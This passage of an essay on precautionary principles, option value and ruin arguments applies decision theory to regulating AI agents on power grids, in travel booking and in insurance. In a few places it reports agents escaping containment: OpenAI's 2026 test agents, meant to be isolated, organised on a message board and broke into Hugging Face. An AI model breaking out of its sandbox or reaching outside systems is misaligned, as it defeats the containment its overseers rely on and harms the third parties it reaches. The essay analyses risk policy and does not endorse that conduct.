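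Critics also think that rules of this kind can lead people to turn down guaranteed gains. In an example similar to one from the philosopher Adam Elga, one bet pays $15 if it rains in a distant town tomorrow and costs $10 if it doesn't. Another pays $15 if it stays dry and costs $10 if it rains. Someone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But if the chance of rain could be anything from 10% to 90%, each bet's expected value could be as low as −$7.50, so a person who judges the bets separately by the maxmin rule will refuse both. She can avoid this by considering them together, but only if she knows the second bet is coming.

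Supporters can defend imprecise probabilities more easily than aversion to them. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (2007) argues that indeterminate beliefs can make Ellsberg's choices rationally permissible. But such beliefs alone don't explain why someone should prefer A to B, and preferring B would be just as rational. Bradley, in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories*, finds that it is hard to justify the aversion with any of three recent decision rules when people make several choices over time. Nehring (2016) makes a more basic objection, that a formula describing someone's choices doesn't explain them. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem likewise shows how people who satisfy certain conditions will choose, but not whether they ought to satisfy those conditions.

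A company can reasonably give some weight to imprecision when the possible loss is large. But a company that rejects the maxmin rule isn't clearly making a mistake, so we cannot use the rule to show that everyone has a reason to refrain.

### Which unknowns deserve attention

Even if unpredictability does not justify caution by itself, some unknown dangers seem worth worrying about. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, imagines a genetically altered earthworm that aerates soil better than the common one and would eventually replace it. In his example, scientists have answered every specific worry, such as erosion and disease. Hansson thinks it would still be reasonable to refuse to release the worm, in case it has bad effects that nobody has thought of.

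Hansson compares releasing the earthworm with building a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark. The bridge might lead to a nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events, but so might the decision not to build it, and there is no reason to take one chain more seriously than the other. Releasing the earthworm, however, involves far more uncertainty than leaving the soil alone. Hansson treats an unknown danger as deserving serious attention only if there is such an asymmetry, though the asymmetry alone is not enough.

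He adds three marks of a serious unknown. The first is novelty, since unknown dangers come mainly from untested things. Physicists once worried that a new particle accelerator might create a form of matter that would swallow the Earth, but they stopped partly because particles from space with at least as much energy already hit the Earth constantly. The second mark is effects with no known limit in space or time. The third is interference with complex systems that have reached a balance, such as ecosystems or the atmosphere, which people may be unable to restore.

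These marks distinguish between AI systems quite well. A refund agent that can spend only the $20,000 in one account has limited financial effects, and if it runs on a widely used model, much about it is already familiar. Thousands of agents that can reach outside computers and organise themselves have effects with no obvious boundary, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026. Trading agents on an electricity grid would interfere with a system that engineers must keep balanced from second to second.

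But the marks don't show whether a danger is real. In 1969 a letter in the journal *Nature* warned against making polywater, a supposed new form of water that might turn all the ordinary water on Earth into more of itself. This danger had all of Hansson's marks, yet polywater turned out not to exist. Hansson himself uses the case to show that heeding a far-fetched warning can hinder science. If scientists had heeded this one, they would not have done the experiments that disproved polywater.

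Ignoring unknown dangers is also risky. Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022) argue in *Introduction* that people often neglect severe uncertainty because exact methods handle it badly, and that this neglect can be disastrous. They mention Hansson's criteria as one proposal for managing severe uncertainty but think much work remains.

Releasing the earthworm makes the future less certain, but the unknown effects could be good as well as bad. The worm might, for example, make the soil better at storing water. The uncertainty favours caution only if we are averse to uncertainty itself, which we need not be, or have some reason to expect the unknown effects to be mostly harmful.

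### Disturbing something that works

The usual reason to expect harm is that a working system has more ways to get worse than to get better. If someone changes a random character in a working computer program, the program may run as before or stop working, but it will hardly ever improve. This would explain why interfering with a balanced system is more worrying than interfering with a heap of sand.

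The biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher gave a similar idea a mathematical form in 1930. He treated an organism's features as coordinates, so that the organism is a point some distance from the best possible point. A random mutation moves the organism in a random direction and helps only if it ends up closer to the best point, so an organism already there can only get worse. If there is only one feature, half of all small moves help. With 100 features, a move of one-tenth the distance to the best point helps about 31% of the time, and a move of four-tenths the distance helps only about 2% of the time.

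The argument is therefore strongest for large disturbances to systems that have many interdependent features and already work well. It also applies within a group of AI agents. Engineers arrange the agents to do a particular job, so an unplanned interaction is more likely to disrupt that job than to improve it. For example, if one agent renames a file that another uses as its price list, the second agent may no longer be able to look up prices.

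The argument is much weaker for a system that works badly. A hospital that runs out of insulin twice a month is far from the best arrangement, so a change has more room to improve it. Hansson tentatively suggests that uncontrolled interference with economies is like interference with ecosystems, and that this favours gradual reform. But an economy can be stable and still serve many people badly. He also points out that, in our experience, some disturbances of complex systems are harmless. If we could not assume this, we would have to consider that a small change to the Church of England's liturgy might cause an ecological disaster in Africa, and planning would be pointless.

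People also choose most changes for a purpose. A hospital that connects an agent to its suppliers expects to save time and catch shortages sooner, so the main effect isn't random. Only the unplanned side effects resemble Fisher's mutations. If people can spot and reverse the harmful changes while keeping the good ones, a system can improve over time even if changes to it usually do harm, as happens with mutations under natural selection.

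Harms can be more frequent than benefits and still be smaller in total. If nine out of ten changes each lose 1 unit of value and the tenth gains 20, the average gain is 1.1 units. Past disturbances may also look more harmful than they were, because investigators write reports about accidents but seldom about lucky coincidences.

Where the argument holds, it gives a reason for caution, which is stronger the larger the unplanned effects could be. Suppose deploying a system brings a planned benefit of 10 and has a 10% chance of an unplanned effect, which is three times as likely to be harmful as helpful and would be the same size either way. Not deploying it would have the higher expected value only if the unplanned effect were larger than 200, or 20 times the planned benefit.

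## What a precautionary principle adds

That calculation needs a probability for the unplanned effect and some idea of its direction, and regulators often have neither. Many rely instead on a precautionary principle, a rule that calls for protective action against a serious threat before anyone has established that the threat is real. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, most versions combine uncertainty with a harm and a protective measure, so they don't call for caution because of unpredictability alone.

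### The common form

A precautionary principle has three parts. The harm condition sets how bad the threatened effect has to be, and the knowledge condition sets how much evidence of it there has to be. The remedy is what someone should do when both conditions hold.

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives a more detailed version. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) quotes a much stronger one, which Brent Blackwelder, president of Friends of the Earth, presented to a US Senate subcommittee in 2002.

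| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | There is a threat, but not full scientific certainty | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| EU guidelines, 2000 | Dangerous effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health | A preliminary scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern, but the evidence is inconclusive | Take proportionate measures after examining costs and benefits, and review them as data arrive |
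| Blackwelder, 2002 | Significant damage to health or the environment | Scientists are unsure of the nature or likelihood of the damage | Stop the activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur |

Suppose a company wants AI agents to trade electricity on a regional grid. In some of its engineers' simulations, the agents all buy or all sell at once and cause a blackout, but nobody has seen this on a real grid. Assume that each version of the precautionary principle covers blackouts, which can kill people who depend on heating or medical equipment.

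Under the Rio wording, the regulator can't reject a cheap limit on trading just because nobody has proved that the agents would cause a blackout. Under the EU guidelines, the simulations probably give reasonable grounds for concern, so the regulator should compare the costs and benefits of a limit and revise it later. Under Blackwelder's version, the agents have to stay off the grid until someone shows that they won't cause a blackout, and no finite number of tests can show that.

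Changing one part of the precautionary principle can also change what the company may do, even if the agents are just as unpredictable. If the EU guidelines required evidence from a real grid, the company could go ahead without a limit. If their harm condition covered only blackouts of a week or more, simulated two-hour blackouts would not count. If the remedy were a ban, the company could not use the agents at all.

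The harm condition can also include a moral premise. UNESCO's version covers "morally unacceptable" harm, which some philosophers take to mean harm to people who have not agreed to the risk. In *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) accept that it can be reasonable to put gains before safety, as heroes do. But they think this changes when the risk falls on others, and cite the comparison that people may play Russian roulette with their own heads but not with someone else's. A traveller who lets an AI agent book flights has accepted the risk of a bad booking, but a patient on a home ventilator has not accepted the risk of a blackout. Lack of consent can't by itself make a risk unacceptable, though, since every car on the road imposes some risk on people who never agreed to it.

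### Sunstein's dilemma

Sunstein thinks precautionary principles are either obvious or useless. Weak versions, like the Rio Declaration's, are truisms because no sensible government waits for certainty before acting on a risk, just as people buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire. Strong versions require regulation whenever there is a plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. Every option, including doing nothing, carries a risk of this kind, so strong versions forbid every option.

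Precautions can also cause harm. For example, a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. When the US was considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had dug wells with even worse water. Similarly, trading agents might cause a blackout on a power grid, but without them the staff might respond too slowly when the wind drops.

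Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle seem to give guidance only because people overlook some risks. People mind losses more than missed gains, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to assume that nature is safe.

The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that weak versions do have consequences. If uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction, regulators can't use a method that delays action whenever probabilities are missing, as cost-benefit analysis often does. Some people also do demand proof before they act. Sunstein himself mentions a survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly steps on global warming until scientists were sure it was a problem.

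Steel also compared cases in which regulators acted late with cases in which critics said they had overreacted. The delays often led to serious and lasting harm. Many of the supposed overreactions involved no regulation, or something mild like a warning label on products containing saccharin. This comparison supports leaning towards earlier action on chemicals and pollution, where most of the evidence comes from, but it supports earlier action on AI less strongly.

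Defenders of stronger versions reply that Sunstein attacks a rule few people hold. Most versions apply only to severe harms, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, adds that requiring firms to show that their products are safe gives them a reason to research the dangers. These replies work well when one option is clearly more dangerous. But on the grid, either option could lead to a severe blackout, so a defender needs a more exact rule.

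### Gardiner's conditions

One candidate is maximin, a version of the maxmin rule that ranks options by their worst outcomes instead of their lowest expected values. It can be absurdly cautious. Suppose one option is worth either 7 or 6, and another is worth either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is more than 5, even if there is a 99% chance that the second is worth 15.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions he adapted from John Rawls. The table applies them to an agent that books travel and to agents that trade on a power grid.

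| Condition | Travel agent | Grid agents |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how likely the outcomes are is impossible or extremely insecure | No, thousands of past bookings show how often it goes wrong | Yes, if no similar grid has used such agents |
| The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees | No, people use it for those gains | Yes, if the agents only make electricity slightly cheaper |
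| The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes | No, a lost fare is bad but bearable | Yes, a long winter blackout could kill many people |
| The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count | Yes, wrong bookings happen | Depends on the evidence |

Gardiner's rule therefore doesn't apply to the travel agent, and its owner can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The rule might apply to the grid, but the second and third conditions also imply that the option chosen under maximin has an acceptable worst case. Grids without AI agents have blackouts too, as Italy's did in 2003. If the worst realistic blackout is equally bad with and without the agents, the two options rank equally under maximin. A critic of the agents would have to show that they make a worse blackout possible, for example because copies of one model could disable several regions at once.

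Some philosophers doubt that precaution needs this rule. Greg Bognar argues that people would reach the same decisions by giving unknown outcomes equal probabilities and maximising expected value. If cheaper electricity is worth 10 and a long blackout −1,000, equal odds give the agents an expected value of −495, so the regulator should refuse the agents even without the rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that assuming equal odds can create an illusion of knowledge. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of different practices from navigation fit our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single rule.

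Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, argues that precaution should rest on avoiding risk rather than on disliking unknown odds. On this view, people may reasonably give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities. If Buchak is right, unpredictability isn't the main reason for precaution, because the same reasoning would apply to a lottery with known odds and a terrible possible outcome.

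### Steel's conditions

Steel's version keeps the three slots, for harm, knowledge and remedy, but requires the remedy to be consistent and efficient. A remedy is consistent if the same version of the principle does not also count against it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent remedies. Regulators first choose a safety target and define harm as missing it. They then choose the least demanding knowledge condition that still lets them apply the principle consistently.

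For the grid, the target could be no blackout longer than a day. If any conceivable cause of such a blackout is enough evidence, the principle counts against both using the agents and banning them. The regulator might therefore count only causes that engineers have reproduced in a simulation. Suppose the engineers have reproduced such a blackout with unrestricted agents, and another in which staff without agents respond too late. The principle then still counts against both unrestricted use and a ban. But if they have found no such blackout when each agent can trade only a small amount per minute, the principle allows the agents to be used with that limit. If a separate backup control system would also meet the target but cost $40 million a year, compared with $2 million for the limit, the regulator should choose the limit.

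For the travel agent, the target could be that no customer loses more than $500 through a booking mistake. The company could ask customers to approve every booking, but a fare might rise by $500 while a customer is asleep. If a loss only has to be conceivable to count, the principle also counts against requiring approval. If the company counts only kinds of loss that it has on record, and its records show expensive wrong bookings but no expensive delays, requiring approval is acceptable. Buying only refundable tickets might be acceptable too, and the company should then choose whichever costs less.

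Steel thus avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes, but only where the evidence distinguishes between the options. If simulations show a day-long blackout under every available plan, the regulator has to accept a lower target or find better evidence, and saying that the agents are unpredictable would not help with either.

### Peterson's impossibility result

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precautionary principles conflict with other reasonable rules of choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) gives simpler and more general proofs of Peterson's two main results.

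Suppose two grid plans each have a 2% chance of catastrophe and are otherwise the same. Plan A has a 1.5% chance of a week-long blackout and a 0.5% chance of a month-long one, and plan B reverses these chances. Peterson's first version of the principle treats options as equally good if they are equally likely to cause a catastrophe, so either plan is acceptable. But it is also reasonable to think that, other things being equal, a plan is better if it makes the worse outcome less likely. That makes only plan A acceptable, so the two principles contradict each other.

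A defender of the precautionary principle can avoid this objection by dropping the rule about ties, as Stewart more or less concedes. The defender gives up little by doing so, but then has to say which catastrophes are worse.

The second result is harder to escape. It combines two assumptions:

1. Suppose two options could each lead to a catastrophe, the catastrophes are equally bad and neither chance is negligible. If one option is sufficiently more likely to lead to its catastrophe, that option is unacceptable.
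2. In at least one such case, the more dangerous option is acceptable, for example because its benefits are much larger.

The assumptions can't both be true, because in the case the second describes, the more dangerous option would have to be both acceptable and unacceptable.

Peterson's own trade-off assumption was stronger. He assumed that people can rank all the options, and that some change in the chance of a catastrophe exactly balances a change in ordinary benefits. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objected that this begs the question against people who think catastrophes and ordinary benefits are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common scale. Steel objected that any choice of the exact balance would be arbitrary.

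Stewart shows that the conflict remains without these assumptions. He assumes only that people can pick at least one acceptable option from any list, not that they can rank the options. For example, an official might accept both a plan that saves more lives and one that protects more privacy, without being able to rank them or call them equally good. Stewart also allows for deep uncertainty, in which probabilities are imprecise or people can't compare how likely events are. The contradiction still follows if there is even one case in which a benefit justifies a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe.

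A defender can drop the second assumption and refuse all such trade-offs. Paul Bartha and colleagues have developed a rule of this kind, under which people avoid catastrophe first and maximise expected value afterwards. Following it can mean giving up large benefits. Suppose the grid agents would raise the yearly chance of a month-long blackout from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, but save 500 lives a year by preventing short blackouts. If the rule treats that increase in risk as large enough to matter, the regulator has to refuse the agents, and would have to refuse them even if they saved 5,000 lives a year.

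The alternative is to drop the first assumption and use precaution only after weighing trade-offs. Stewart describes a rule that first keeps every option with the highest expected value under at least one reasonable probability, then applies the maxmin rule to those options. The table gives the expected values of three plans when the chance of failure could be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

| Plan | At 0% | At 10% |
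|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted trading | 10 | −1 |
| Expensive backup power | 0 | 5 |
| Light limits on trading | 2 | 2 |

At every probability in the range, either unrestricted trading or backup power is worth at least about 3.1, so light limits are never the best plan. The rule discards them and then chooses backup power, whose lowest value is 0. A very cautious person might object that light limits guaranteed 2, and putting trade-offs first does sacrifice that guarantee.

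### The knowledge condition

Two of Gardiner's conditions seem to conflict, because it is unclear how anyone could know that an outcome is realistic without knowing how likely it is. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, answers that the probabilities must be unclear rather than absent. Anyone with grounds for calling an outcome realistic has some evidence about its probability, even if that evidence supports only a wide range. A precautionary principle therefore doesn't apply when people know nothing about a possible harm, because they have no grounds for calling it realistic.

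Hopster separates two questions that people often confuse: whether the evidence makes a harm a real possibility, and how much more evidence they need to justify precaution. The second question arises only if the harm is a real possibility, and the greater the harm, the less additional evidence they need. Without the first question, anyone could justify a ban by imagining a large enough disaster. For example, Hopster thinks the severity of the illnesses some people fear from 5G phone networks is irrelevant because the fear has no credible scientific basis.

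The amount of evidence needed also depends on the remedy. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify warning the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. The economist Alan Randall would accept weaker evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce more evidence. On his view, a trading limit that also records how the agents behave needs less evidence than one that doesn't.

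Regulators can reasonably act on evidence that would be too weak for a scientific journal. Scientists usually try hardest to avoid false alarms, whereas a regulator may worry more about missing a real danger. Toxicologists, for example, often set the limit for people at one hundredth of the dose that seems safe for animals, without having to believe that people are 100 times more sensitive.

#### Doubts about the evidence

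J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson raised a puzzle about weak evidence. Suppose a simulation gives a 10% yearly chance of a long blackout, but engineers think there is only a 20% chance that the simulation is right. If they multiply the two, they get 2%, so the less they trust the simulation, the less reason they have for precaution. Carter and Peterson think less trust should instead be a reason for more precaution, since a bad simulation might have missed something worse.

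Hopster defends multiplication if people first choose the worst outcome that is realistic given all the evidence. Doubts about the evidence then make that outcome less credible. But multiplying leaves out the chance of a blackout if the simulation is wrong. If that chance is 1%, the total chance of a blackout is 2.8%, and if it is 30%, the total is 26%. Doubting a simulation can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for precaution, depending on what else the engineers know about the grid.

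#### Whether coupling and past incidents are enough

Tight coupling is evidence that a fault could spread before anyone can stop it, but not that a serious fault will occur or that a particular disaster is realistic. Chemical regulators use similar evidence. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, recommends paying attention to signs of possible harm such as a substance's mobility and persistence. If a chemical spreads widely and doesn't break down, any harm it causes will be hard to contain. Coupling can justify closer study of AI agents for the same reason.

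Experiments by Vaid and by Wu and colleagues add evidence of a plausible mechanism, the spread of misbehaviour through a group of connected agents, but the rates they found would not necessarily apply to a grid.

Past incidents are better evidence for harms of the same kind than for other harms. After the attack on Hugging Face, nobody can reasonably dismiss the possibility that agents with hacking skills and a route to the internet will break into outside computers. That threat easily meets the knowledge condition, and would have met it to some extent in May, when OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board.

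The threat to the grid depends on a longer chain of events. The agents would have to act together, their trades would have to unbalance the grid, and the grid's protective equipment would have to fail to contain the imbalance. The flash crash of 2010 is good evidence for the first step but not for the other two, since share prices can collapse and recover without anyone losing electricity. Tests on a detailed model of the actual grid could provide evidence about those two steps. Until then, the case for running the tests and imposing a cheap trading limit is reasonable, but the case for a permanent ban is much weaker.

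The travel agent is the reverse case, because there is plenty of evidence that it could book the wrong flight, but the harm is small. A precautionary principle might become relevant if millions of such agents ran on one model and could all cancel bookings during the same evacuation. The company would then need evidence about that specific failure, which it could gather by, for example, giving many copies of the agent the same false storm warning.

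### Precaution as a way of inquiring

Peterson's result applies to precaution as a rule for choosing between options. Stirling thinks precaution is mainly useful for deciding how to investigate those options. He argues that ordinary risk assessment gives false confidence when people can't list the possible outcomes or estimate their probabilities. In those cases, he says, precaution should lead regulators to consider more scenarios, look for gaps in their knowledge, consult people outside the usual fields and compare alternatives. They should also examine the claimed benefits as closely as the risks, and hold the status quo to the same standards.

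Stirling also wants regulators to study how institutions actually behave, including whether people follow the rules. He gives the example of farmers' large-scale misuse of antibiotics in animal feed. Regulators examining OpenAI's hacking tests could likewise have asked who would see an alert and whether that person could stop the tests. For the grid, regulators would ask whether better weather forecasts could provide most of the agents' benefits with less danger.

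Stirling describes precaution as steering innovation rather than stopping it, since holding back one technology can help another. This is a good answer to the charge that precaution means opposing all new technology. But his approach gives regulators little guidance on when to end an inquiry, which can go on for years, or what to do if the evidence is still divided. They would still need something like Steel's conditions to reach a decision.

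Critics think precaution has already distorted AI regulation. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American think tank AEI, warns that precautionary rules can distort regulators' priorities, protect established firms from competition and stifle innovation. It also argues that the EU's approach, which sorts AI systems by the risk regulators expect from each use, suits older data-analysis systems better than large language models. AEI would prefer separate rules for specific applications.

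The criticism is partly right, because one language model can both book travel and trade electricity, so it is hard to assign the model itself a level of risk. But separate rules for each application are compatible with precaution, and both Gardiner's and Steel's conditions lead to different conclusions about those two jobs. AEI's proposal works less well for coupled systems. A travel agent, an airline's pricing agent and a bank's fraud-detection agent could each follow the rules for its own application and still leave thousands of people stranded, if a sudden rise in fares led the bank's agent to block every rebooking.

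## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Regulators who apply a precautionary principle decide on the evidence they have, but often they could wait a year and decide when they know more. In 1974 economists found that waiting can be the better choice, even for people who don't mind risk, if a mistake would be permanent and the wait will teach them something.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between preserving and developing natural land. An owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but an owner who develops it can't undo the development. Option value is the value of keeping such a choice open until one knows more. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved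 that planners who replace unknown future values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often.

Suppose a health insurer wants to connect its AI agents to hospitals' agents so that they can approve treatments in minutes. There is a 70% chance that the connection is safe and brings a gain of 100, and a 30% chance that it leaks patients' records, a loss of 200 that nobody can undo. If the insurer waits a year, the gain from a safe connection falls to 85.

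| Choice | If the connection is safe (70%) | If it leaks (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect now | +100 | −200 | +10 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, then decide | +85 | 0 | +59.5 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then connect | +85 | −200 | −0.5 |

An insurer that learns whether the connection is safe will connect only if it is, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 85, or 59.5. If the insurer learns nothing during the year, connecting afterward is worth −0.5 and dropping the plan is worth 0, both less than connecting at once.

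Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains why the option value can't be negative. Someone who learns before choosing can pick the best option in each case, so the average value of those picks is at least as high as the value of the one option that looks best on average. The option value is the difference between the two. For the insurer it is 59.5, because the most it can expect if it waits but learns nothing is 0. If people learn nothing by waiting, the difference disappears, and as OECD's *Quasi-option value* puts it, "there is nothing to be gained by delay."

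The loss also has to be hard to reverse. Suppose the agents might overpay some hospitals, but the insurer could switch the agents off and recover most of the money, for a total loss of 20. Connecting now would be worth 70 − 6 = 64, which is better than waiting. In this example, waiting is better only if the loss is greater than 35.

Even with an irreversible loss and perfect learning, waiting is worthwhile only if the danger is likely enough. If the chance of a leak were 3%, connecting now would be worth 91 and waiting about 82. Waiting is the better choice only when the chance is above about 7%. An insurer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the probability before it can use option value as a reason to wait.

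Waiting can be worthwhile even if the insurer's findings are imperfect. If a year of study would identify every safe connection as safe but detect only half of the leaking ones, waiting would still be worth 29.5. But the findings must still be true when the insurer acts, and it may learn little about an AI model from a year spent studying its predecessor.

### A small trial

The insurer could also start with 5% of its patients and extend the connection to the rest after a year if nothing leaks. Suppose the trial shows whether the connection is safe, and gains and losses are proportional to the number of patients. If the connection is safe, the insurer gains 5 from the trial and 95% of 85 from the rest, a total of 85.75. If it leaks, the insurer loses 10. The expected value of the trial is 0.7 × 85.75 − 0.3 × 10, or about 57. That is slightly less than the value of waiting when the answer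 will arrive without a trial, but such cases are rare because somebody usually has to run a system to find out what it does.

Harm often grows faster than scale, which makes a small trial look even better. A fall from ten metres injures a person far more than ten falls from one metre, as Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. If the damage from a leak grew with the square of the number of patients, the 5% trial would risk a loss of only 0.5.

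#### Why tight coupling spoils small trials

A small connected trial may still put every patient at risk, because the agents that handle 5% of the patients may have access to a hospital database that holds everyone's records. A leak would then cost the full 200, and the trial would be worth almost exactly 0. That is worse than connecting everyone at once, because the insurer would take the whole risk while postponing most of the gain. OpenAI's hacking tests in 2026 were a trial of this kind, since agents the company had meant to isolate broke into Hugging Face.

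A separated trial stays small but can miss the danger. The insurer could use invented patients and simulated hospitals, so that no real record can leak. But if the leak happens only when a real hospital's agent sends a request that nobody thought to simulate, the trial will go well whether or not the connection is safe. If the insurer trusts the result and connects everyone, it gets −0.5, the same as if it had waited and learned nothing. Taleb and colleagues argue more generally that in some complex systems no controlled experiment can show all the real-world consequences.

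Even a connected and contained trial can mislead if the harm has a threshold. Taleb and colleagues give the example of a coffee cup, which survives any number of faint tremors but breaks in one strong earthquake. Groups of agents can have thresholds too. Suppose each agent deals with every other agent, and each failure at full scale would cause 1.2 more on average. With 5% as many agents, each failure would cause only about 0.06 more, so the cascades that threaten the full system would almost never appear in the trial.

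#### Partial ways out

One remedy is to test a small but complete system. The insurer could connect all the patients on an island that has its own hospital and database. The agents would interact as densely as they would anywhere else, but a leak could reach only the islanders' records. This test would be better than a trial on 5% of patients everywhere at revealing harms that appear only above a threshold density of interaction. It wouldn't reveal problems that involve kinds of hospital the island doesn't have.

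The insurer could also have its agents answer real requests, but record the answers instead of sending them. That would show how the agents respond to real hospitals, but not how the hospitals' agents would reply, and the leak might depend on the second or third message in an exchange.

Taleb and colleagues recommend barriers that keep a shock from spreading, so that people can explore while any harm stays local. In the insurer's case, the hospital database could release only the records of patients in the trial. The barrier doesn't have to be perfect. Even with a 10% chance that it fails to contain a leak, the trial is still worth about 51. But someone has to build the barrier where the agents can't change it, and has to know about every route around it. OpenAI did not know about every route.

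### When the choice is how much

A company can usually choose how much to do now, not just whether to act, and this complicates the theory. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) found that some conclusions about option value need changing when people can develop only part of the land. According to *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002), the 1974 results hold when the choice is all-or-nothing or when benefits are proportional to how much is done.

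In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a more general condition, based on what one more unit of activity today will be worth in future. That value depends on what people come to believe in the meantime. People who expect to learn more should do less now if more varied beliefs lower that value on average, and more if they raise it. Narain and colleagues describe one of Epstein's examples, in which a factory owner has to buy machines before knowing the product's price and can later change only the workforce. If workers can replace machines easily enough, the prospect of learning the price makes the owner buy fewer machines. Otherwise the owner buys more.

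In *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000), Gollier, Jullien and Treich applied this to precaution. In their model, people use a product that may turn out to be toxic, and the harm depends on their total use over time. Two societies face the same risk, but one expects its scientists to learn more before the next period. Gollier and colleagues asked whether that society should use less of the product now. In their conclusion, "more uncertainty" means that beliefs may change more in future, although nobody knows less today.

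Expecting to know more later has two opposing effects on how much a society should hold back now. The society can adapt to what it learns, so it is better off on average and has less reason to hold back. But how much it uses later will depend on what it learns, which makes its future more variable and gives it a reason to build up a reserve. The second effect is stronger only if people's prudence (how much more they save when their future becomes riskier) is more than twice their risk aversion (how much they dislike a gamble). If v is the value people get from consumption, the condition is −v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′).

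For the common family of preferences with constant relative risk aversion γ, risk aversion is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, where x is consumption, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. People with a γ of exactly 1 are indifferent to a gamble that is equally likely to double or halve everything they consume, so the condition holds only for people who would accept that gamble. Many people would refuse it. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100. In their simulation, the prospect of better information cut present use from 10 to 4 when γ was 0.5 but increased it when γ was 2.

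Adding irreversibility, so that people could not remove what had already built up, always favoured caution. In the simulation with γ at 0.5, it reduced present use to below 2. When γ is above 1, the two effects work in opposite directions, and either can be larger. Gollier and Treich therefore say in *Option Value and Precaution* that the economic case for this kind of precaution is weak.

Narain and colleagues disagree, arguing that the condition on prudence is sufficient but not necessary, so precaution may be right even where the condition fails. They also argue that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also concludes that irreversibility favours caution more widely than economists had thought, but finds an exception when people strongly resist shifting consumption from one period to another.

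The insurer's original calculation still holds, because its choice was all or nothing. The dispute matters if the harm builds up with use, for example if the insurer hands over more decisions each year and its staff lose the skill to make them. Then expecting to know more next year isn't automatically a reason to hand over fewer decisions this year, even if the lost skill would be hard to recover.

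### The ruin argument

Taleb and colleagues think that some losses don't belong in such calculations at all. A gambler who loses everything can't play the next round, however good the odds are. They call such a loss ruin, and for humanity it would mean something like extinction. Suppose each release of some technology has a 1% chance of causing ruin. The chance of surviving 100 releases is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving 500 is below 1%, even though any single release may look like a reasonable risk.

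They add that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and any real chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. They reserve their precautionary principle for these cases. They think it applies to genetically modified crops, which can spread and breed with wild plants, but not to small-scale nuclear power, whose accidents stay local. The test is whether harm can spread through the whole system, and they believe analysts can often tell this from the system's connections without knowing what the harm would be.

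The argument also makes uncertainty itself a reason for caution. Suppose the effect of a release follows a bell curve with an average of +10, and ruin begins at −100. If the standard deviation is 30, the chance of ruin is about 1 in 8,000. If people know less and the standard deviation is 60, the chance is about 1 in 30, although the average hasn't changed. Better outcomes become more likely too, but they can't make up for extinction. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read concludes that doubts about climate models are a reason to cut emissions sooner. Read limits this to situations where the possible gain is fairly small and the possible loss is open-ended.

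That limit means the argument needs more than unpredictability. It also needs a loss that nobody can recover from, and a risk that people take repeatedly and that stays much the same each time.

#### Whether the loss is unrecoverable

Few losses amount to ruin in Taleb's sense. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction, so the word needs a definition to be useful. The leaked health records are permanently public, but the patients and the insurer carry on. A bankruptcy ruins a company, but its customers can go elsewhere. Connected AI agents could cause that kind of ruin only if their failures could spread through systems that everyone depends on and nobody could restore.

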